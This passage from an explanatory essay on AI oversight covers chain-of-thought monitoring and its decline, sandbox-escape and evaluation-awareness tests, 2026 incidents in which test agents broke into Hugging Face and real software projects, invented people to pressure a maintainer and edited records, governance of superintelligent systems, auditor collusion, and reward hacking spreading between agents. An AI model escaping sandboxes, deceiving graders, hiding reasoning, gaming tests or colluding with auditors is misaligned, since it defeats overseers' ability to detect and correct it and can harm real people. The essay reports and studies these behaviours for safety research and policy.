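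The monitor can also be weaker than the model it watches. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, showed that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a more capable model, o3-mini, for cheating on programming tasks. This worked because o3-mini had put its plans into words that GPT-4o could read.

Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on how developers train the model. In an essay from September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes rewarding the model for good results without rewarding or punishing its reasoning, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide anything there. If developers punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway, which is the "obfuscation" in the title of Baker and colleagues' paper. OpenAI hid the chain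 of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it.

Researchers knew early on that chain-of-thought monitoring might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival AI companies, UK AISI and several other organisations, called it a "new and fragile opportunity". At the end of 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* still found that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

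### Why OpenAI's chief scientist relies on it less

Nine months later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and gave three reasons.

Models now work in more complicated settings, where an agent's reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is getting harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too.

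Models have also become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. A model that can keep a subject out of its chain of thought when a researcher asks it to might be able to do so unprompted.

Finally, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they answer immediately. If the grid's AI could assess the whole network this way, its chain of thought might contain only the order to cut off the town.

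Pachocki considers these problems "not necessarily insurmountable". But he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident people can be in monitoring. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### What the British tests found

In December 2026, UK AISI published measurements that bear on two of Pachocki's reasons. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. The institute tested silent reasoning by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

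The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models omit things without being told to.

A third test measured how well a monitor works when it sees only a model's actions. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an AI can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for an even newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

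The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The model tested was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that elaborate misconduct still leaves plenty of evidence. Short, simple misconduct is harder to catch, and cutting off a town might take a single command.

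According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own work, although their reasoning remained transparent when they did.

The institute expected this decline but was surprised by its speed. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will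 reverse by itself.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers also test models in realistic situations before release to look for bad behaviour. These tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by UK AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

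If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only about 40 out of 1,000 runs like those of Mythos 5.2 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. A fault that appears in 1% of such runs would have about a two-thirds chance of not appearing in any of those 40.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes behaviour, or even whether it makes it better or worse.

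A test can make a model look either better or worse than it would be in real use. A model that believes it is in a simulation may see no harm in an attack, and so behave worse than it would if it knew the target was real. This matters for the incidents of 2026, in which several models attacked real targets after writing that those targets were simulated.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report.

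| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | On-call staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' access, but resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, which had taken place on 11–13 July | It had contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
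| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI showed unexpected behaviour | Staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced that it had caught an autonomous agent. Yet OpenAI had its first alert two weeks before the break-in began, and in late May one of its teams had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The people responsible for responding to incidents did not learn how significant these signs were. An attempt in early July to stop the agents from exchanging messages also failed because they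 soon found another way to do it, according to Fortune (2026).

None of this required people to understand anything beyond their intelligence. Staff had the alerts and could have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This judgment relies on hindsight but is plausible, because the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on everyday coding work rather than research tests.

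Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the service that ran the agents and brought it back with restrictions. According to The Next Web, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains models by rewarding results, on its newest models for two weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that chief executive Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a serious alert have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

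### The British institute's own incident

UK AISI had a similar experience within days, while testing seven models on a hacking exercise. The models were deliberately given internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer.

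The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and ended every run within an hour. The human maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it had opened it only in a secure environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

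Three days passed because nobody had built a monitor to watch this test as it ran. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

In both incidents, people stopped the agents soon after they understood what was happening. This is evidence that people are not yet helpless, but these agents were easy to stop because they ran on computers that their overseers controlled and nobody depended on the agents' work. A country that relied on an AI for its electricity could not end every run within an hour.

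The incidents also reveal little about an AI that is trying hard to avoid detection. OpenAI found little evidence that its models had tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. However, the agent in the British test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after somebody challenged it in public.

Testing shortly before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. Both incidents took place during internal tests.

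### When the reasoning misleads the reader

Anthropic discovered its own incidents much later. During hacking tests that should have had no internet access, Claude models broke into real outside systems because somebody had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 records and announced them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Good records let people notice a decision months afterwards, when it may be too late to reverse it.

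In the most worrying of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Its chain of thought contained repeated statements that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic at first accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgment and said that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them.

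Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors made the same mistake when the company ran them on the old records. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The chain of thought was readable, but its error made the attack seem acceptable.

Anthropic's researchers found ways around this. They restarted the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly affected what Mythos 5 did, so its stated belief probably did not drive its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. An overseer who cannot trust an AI's explanation can still learn something by rerunning its decision under different conditions,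 provided the overseer controls the computers the AI runs on.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

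### Signs of improvement

In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the original fault, but more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning in a separate test.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of its test but also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater evaluation awareness explains the change. Both may have contributed, and the published rates cannot show how much each did.

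Ordinary precautions also made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, including the case that the monitors reading the reasoning had missed.

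Interpretability research could eventually make overseers less dependent on what a model writes. Researchers try to work out what a model is representing from its activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. Anthropic already does this in its audits to check whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Pachocki hopes to combine this approach with chain-of-thought monitoring by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals.

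The evidence from these methods is still weak. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic says only that its readings "weakly suggested" a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Training a model against such readings might teach it to defeat them, just as punishing bad reasoning might teach it to disguise that reasoning.

### The capability gap or choices in training?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates what makes chains of thought harder to monitor. It measures how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. A model could do more without written reasoning if it became better at predicting text or if developers changed its architecture in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase its control over its written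 reasoning.

Developers can choose an architecture, change how they use reinforcement learning, or stop training on other models' text. Giving up better text prediction would be harder, because it is a large part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, but it calls both of its measures imperfect. A year earlier, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used then.

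Even the part of the decline that comes from greater capability is not strictly caused by the gap in capability between model and overseer. If a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, a monitor as capable as the model has no more text to read than a person does. A monitor with access to the model's activations might help even if it were much less capable. The decline therefore makes reading a model's written reasoning a less reliable way to notice problems, but it does not show that noticing them is structurally impossible.

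One evaluator told Axios that tighter sandboxes and better monitoring help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than you. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people need to see what an AI is doing to contain it, and that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

How much people will be able to monitor still depends partly on AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that companies could easily lose chain-of-thought monitoring through their development choices, and recommends that they publish tests of it. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. OpenAI already uses an extra 20% in computing power for monitoring, according to The Next Web. A company that also gave up some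 capability to keep its models readable would risk falling behind competitors that did not.

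## Could institutions hold a superintelligent system to account?

Legislatures, courts and boards of directors can try to force companies that would rather not pay for readable AI to do so. These institutions already control people who know far more than they do. Few members of a hospital's board could perform a heart operation, but the board can suspend a surgeon whose patients keep dying. Of the replies to the argument for impossibility, this one has the most historical precedent. On this view, people need not lose control just because they will understand less than the AI does.

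### How people control experts

Principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation, starts from the fact that agents usually know more about a task than the principals who delegate it, and that principals can't watch everything their agents do. Principals respond by choosing agents carefully, tying their pay to results, inspecting some of their work and dismissing those who perform badly.

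Inspection doesn't have to be complete. If cheating would gain an agent g, the principal detects it with probability p, and the penalty is L, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × L > g

A railway that catches one fare dodger in twenty can deter the rest with a fine of more than twenty times the fare, and its inspectors don't need to know how to drive a train to enforce it.

People harmed by a decision can also help detect problems. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which a legislature routinely inspects an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for complaints and then investigates. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, which take less of their time and effort and point to cases that somebody cares about. Residents of the town that lost its electricity could raise an alarm, because they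 know the lights are out even if they don't understand the grid. But nobody would raise an alarm about ten years of neglected maintenance, which only a patrol would find. An alarm also achieves nothing unless whoever answers it can work out what went wrong.

Courts can review experts' decisions without redoing their work. A judge reviewing a regulator's decision mostly asks whether the regulator had the legal power to make it, followed the required procedure, heard the people affected and considered the relevant facts. A judge can therefore strike down a nuclear plant's licence without knowing how to build the plant. In the town's case, a judge could ask whether the AI had followed the legal order of priority for disconnecting customers. But a very capable system could easily pass such tests by producing flawless paperwork for a bad decision.

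### What central banks answer for

Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election even if inflation follows later. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks to illustrate accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens divides into transparency, answerability and sanctions. Central banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their officials must testify before legislatures, and politicians decide whom to appoint next.

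In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the governor of the Bank of England must write the finance minister an open letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank had missed the target without understanding its models.

The war in Ukraine had driven up energy prices, which made it harder to tell whether the Bank was to blame. But members of parliament could consult economists who understood monetary policy as well as the Bank's staff did, and the Bank later had Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, review its forecasting. Rost argues that this kind of accountability works only because the gap between central bankers and their overseers is modest. No human could review a superintelligence's work as Bernanke reviewed the Bank's.

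Central banks also answer for their general performance, not for single decisions. A homeowner whose mortgage payments rise can't appeal against the interest rate. Parliament could oversee the grid's AI in the same way, by limiting the hours that households spend without power, questioning the energy ministry every year and replacing the AI if it exceeded the limit. Governments often change software suppliers, which counts against Rost's claim that replacing officials has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. The difficulty is having a second supplier ready. Even if all this worked, it would protect towns in general but wouldn't help a particular town that had lost power.

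### Six tests for an AI in government

Rost's main claim is that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that the people who govern and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. To see what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over one limited area. Lower levels of government keep authority over everything else, people can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and that role lapses unless they renew it. The AI tries to do its job, so its failures do not come from bad intentions. An AI that ran only the electricity grid would fit fairly well.

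Rost then applies six tests, each first to a human institution and then to the AI.

| Test | What it requires | Human institution | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The AI's authority has a justification that citizens can assess | COMPAS, a program that US courts use in sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | People can see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
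| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its power to interfere | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | The EU's "yellow card" procedure | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Government still functions if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

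Rost requires a proposal to pass every test, which is strict, since the human institutions don't pass perfectly either. Under the yellow card procedure, national parliaments with a third of the votes can make the European Commission reconsider a proposed law. Twelve parliaments did this in 2012, and the Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support, not because it accepted their objections. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added layers of supervision but gave the international Financial Stability Board no enforcement power.

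Rome had more success for a time. In an emergency, it could appoint a dictator with almost unlimited power for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint to the fact that the dictator belonged to a society that expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. When those conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to grow and outlast the emergency.

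### Hidden reasons and incomprehensible ones

COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Its developer kept its workings a trade secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to continue consulting it as long as they received warnings about its limits. The program was a simple statistical model that a judge could have understood if the developer had revealed it. Rost calls this opacity, and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people have full access to the reasoning but their minds cannot follow it. Only incomprehensibility results from the capability gap itself, while better tools or disclosure laws can reduce opacity.

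Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because an AI restricted to reasoning that people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth using. This does not follow if the advantage comes partly from speed, memory or breadth. In the persuasion experiments, for example, the AI's lead over elite debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. People can check a justification made of a million ordinary steps by sampling it or writing a program to check it. Rost concedes that if the problem turns out to be opacity, the failure on legitimacy becomes a technical problem. Nobody yet knows how many of a superintelligence's decisions would depend on ideas that people could not grasp at all.

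People could also judge an AI by its record without understanding its reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and a good record is evidence that it does. Rost considers judging by record the most promising approach but sees two obstacles. The AI's actions change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them, and the AI can influence the measures people use to judge it.

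The grid illustrates the second obstacle. Suppose the AI must keep the average household's time without power below ten minutes a year. In a country of 10 million households, it could cut off one town of 5,000 households for 100 hours every winter. This would add only three minutes to the national average, so the published figures would still look excellent.

### Checks that fail together

A central bank can be secretive and still be answerable, because a parliamentary committee can question its officials, and politicians can replace them even if the questioning reveals little. Rost argues that such checks stop being independent of one another when an agent is far more capable than its overseers, since each depends on the overseers being able to evaluate its work. When they lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together.

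Extra checks add little safety when they all share a blind spot. Deterrence is also weaker against a more capable agent, which is harder to catch and better at avoiding punishment. If the chance of catching it fell from one in twenty to one in two hundred and the expected penalty once caught halved, deterrence would be twenty times weaker.

However, some checks work without anyone evaluating the system's decisions. Romans needed only a calendar to know when a dictator's six months were over. A law that reconnects every town after six hours needs only a clock, and a local gas turbine needs only fuel. In Rost's own analysis, corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience fail for separate reasons, which leaves room for such checks. An AI could still try to evade them, but it would have to defeat each one separately, and confusing its overseers would not be enough.

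### Three classes of failure

Rost sorts the failures by what it would take to fix them. The failures on accountability and corrigibility are contingent, meaning they come from the limits of present technology. The failures on subsidiarity and resilience persist however engineers build the AI, but new institutions might fix them. The failures on legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory, because nobody has worked out what it means to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the justification, or to contest an agent that outperforms them at everything.

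Rost calls four of the six failures structural, but this is a weaker claim than saying they are structurally impossible to fix. Failures that better institutions can cure do not follow from the capability gap alone, which leaves only legitimacy and non-domination as failures that might. The legitimacy failure assumes that the system's reasoning is truly incomprehensible, and the non-domination failure assumes that people could not use their override in practice. Whether they could use it depends partly on the system's intelligence and partly on what they had handed over to it. The table classes accountability as "contingent", but it may belong in a worse class, since Rost admits that the label may understate how its parts fail together.

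The failure on subsidiarity is the easiest to picture, because limited mandates often grow. Rost describes three ways this could happen. A legislature pleased with the AI's handling of electricity may vote to give it gas and water too. In a crisis, the AI may successfully exceed its mandate, for example by taking over the railways during a storm to move fuel, and parliament may approve afterwards. Or the mandate's boundaries may be vague from the start. Heating affects demand for electricity, so an AI responsible for the grid has a reason to control thermostats.

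Each route needs its own barrier: constitutional limits that are hard to amend, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body that decides where the AI's authority ends. The voluntary route may be the hardest to block, since every step is democratic and probably sensible. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes the risk of a similar process across a whole society.

### Is the verdict built into the tests?

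Rost raises an obvious objection. The tests come from democratic theory, which requires that citizens can understand and contest what their rulers do. An AI that nobody can understand or contest will fail the tests by definition.

Rost replies that the tests gave varied results for human institutions. Central banks mostly satisfied accountability, for example, while COMPAS partly failed on legitimacy. The tests therefore don't fail everything, but the comparison included only institutions made up of people or their simple tools, so it can't show that the tests are fair to a superintelligence. In a better reply, Rost accepts that the tests embody democratic commitments and uses the failures to identify which of those commitments depend on similar minds. This shows what would break if the capability gap became unbridgeable, but not that the gap will become unbridgeable. The objection barely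 applies to the tests for resilience and subsidiarity, because whether a country can keep its electricity running without the AI doesn't depend on democratic theory.

The framework also assumes a single superintelligent AI. Rost chose this as the simplest case and says that several AIs with different goals, each checking the others, would change the results for resilience and non-domination.

### Setting AIs to check one another

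James Madison, who helped write the US constitution, doubted in 1788 that written limits, or "parchment barriers", would stop politicians from grabbing power. He wanted officials whose ambitions would restrain each other. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay on an OpenAI blog, applies this idea to AI. Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. Ball also wants institutions that can trace an AI's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, which would at least give people harmed by those actions someone to sue.

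Suppose that one AI runs the grid and another, from a different developer, audits every decision to disconnect a town. The auditor could review those decisions as the first AI's equal, which no human economist or engineer could do. It would need readings from meters that the first AI does not control. People could then adopt a rule that no town loses power for more than an hour unless both AIs agree. They would not have to judge which of two superhuman arguments was better, but they would have to accept that some justified cuts would end too early.

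Rivalry among the powerful does not automatically help the weak. For example, competition between logging companies has never given gorillas a say in logging. Separating powers protects people only if they keep one of those powers themselves, such as the right to choose and dismiss the auditor.

The auditor might also collude with the AI it audits. Imagine that two AIs audit each other repeatedly. Each gets 2 points per round while they cover up each other's mistakes. One that exposes the other gets 5 points at once, but only 1 point in every later round because the other stops cooperating. If the arrangement continues after each round with probability q, covering up pays better in the long run when

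2/(1 − q) > 5 + q/(1 − q)

which is true when q is above 0.75, or when the two expect to work together for more than four rounds on average. Frequent rotation of auditors therefore discourages collusion, and so do bigger rewards for exposing a mistake. With a reward of 10 points instead of 5, the threshold rises to nine rounds. Human accountants face the same temptation, and EU law makes large listed companies change their audit firm periodically.

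Collusion can arise without a secret agreement. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned, without communicating, to keep prices high by punishing any program that cut its price. Two copies of one AI model might not even need that threat, since they may share the same goals.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AIs may also pick up bad behavior just from seeing each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to game the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway,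 for example by outputting the wrong answer.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table combines results from several of them.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
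| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no mark and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw its verdicts cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited acceptance in their reasoning. The other is that the record shows agents a method that passes the test, which may be why many copied even a rejected cheat.

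Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment where agents tackled two problems in one conversation, the cheating rate on the second was 70% if they had seen an accepted cheat during the first and 32% if they had not.

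These agents were teammates working on the same kind of task, so the experiments don't directly test rivals or auditors. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a network of AIs overseeing a country's infrastructure would probably share records too, and the results suggest some precautions. Auditors should reach their verdicts before they see each other's, and warnings should arrive before anyone approves the work. Perhaps auditors should also remove rejected tricks from the shared record, though Vaid has not tested this.

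The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. An auditing panel of different models therefore looks safer than a panel of copies of whichever model did best in the latest test.

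### What the law already gives the town

If the town is in the European Union, two laws are relevant to its case. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

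If the AI's reasoning were incomprehensible, no one could honestly claim to meet the requirement to interpret its output, and regulators would have to forbid the system or let the requirement become a formality. The rule on stopping may help the town more. It requires a button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". If shutting down the AI would black out the country, no safe state exists, so a strict regulator could insist that the operator keep engineers who can run the network by hand.

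The Act gives these powers to the operator's staff, not to the residents. Residents can alert the authority that enforces the Act to a problem by filing a complaint. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure, including electricity. The residents therefore have no right under the Act to learn why the town lost power.

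The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts important decisions that a machine alone makes about individuals. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. But the GDPR covers only the use of personal data. It would probably apply to an AI that chose which households to cut off by their meter readings or medical records, but probably not to one that cut off the town because a line was overloaded.

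The EU's highest court has interpreted these rights in a way that partly answers Rost. In 2025 it decided the case of an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month. The court ruled that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation, and that it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. A resident could use such an explanation without following the AI's reasoning. For example, an engineer could investigate the claim "You would have kept your power if the smelter had used 20 megawatts less", provided the measurements can be trusted.

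### Evaluators inside the companies

The town's rights would mean more if an independent evaluator had examined the AI before it took over the grid. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

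Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees workspace and equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give detailed terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions.

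| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models, but the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

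OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the promise but is glad to have it, since nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

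Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot remove the supervisors its regulator sends. The regulator can also order a bank to change its conduct, whereas embedded evaluators can notice and assess problems but can't overrule anyone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may "not amount to much" if it has little influence on companies' decisions.

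If the grid's AI came from a company with embedded evaluators, the evaluators might discover that the model sometimes falsified its records, and warn the ministry before it handed the grid over to the model. They could not tell the town why it had lost power, because they would be monitoring the developer rather than the grid.

Evaluators might not be free to publish their evidence either. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies wanted to protect their trade secrets, which can include information needed to judge a model's risks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic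 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

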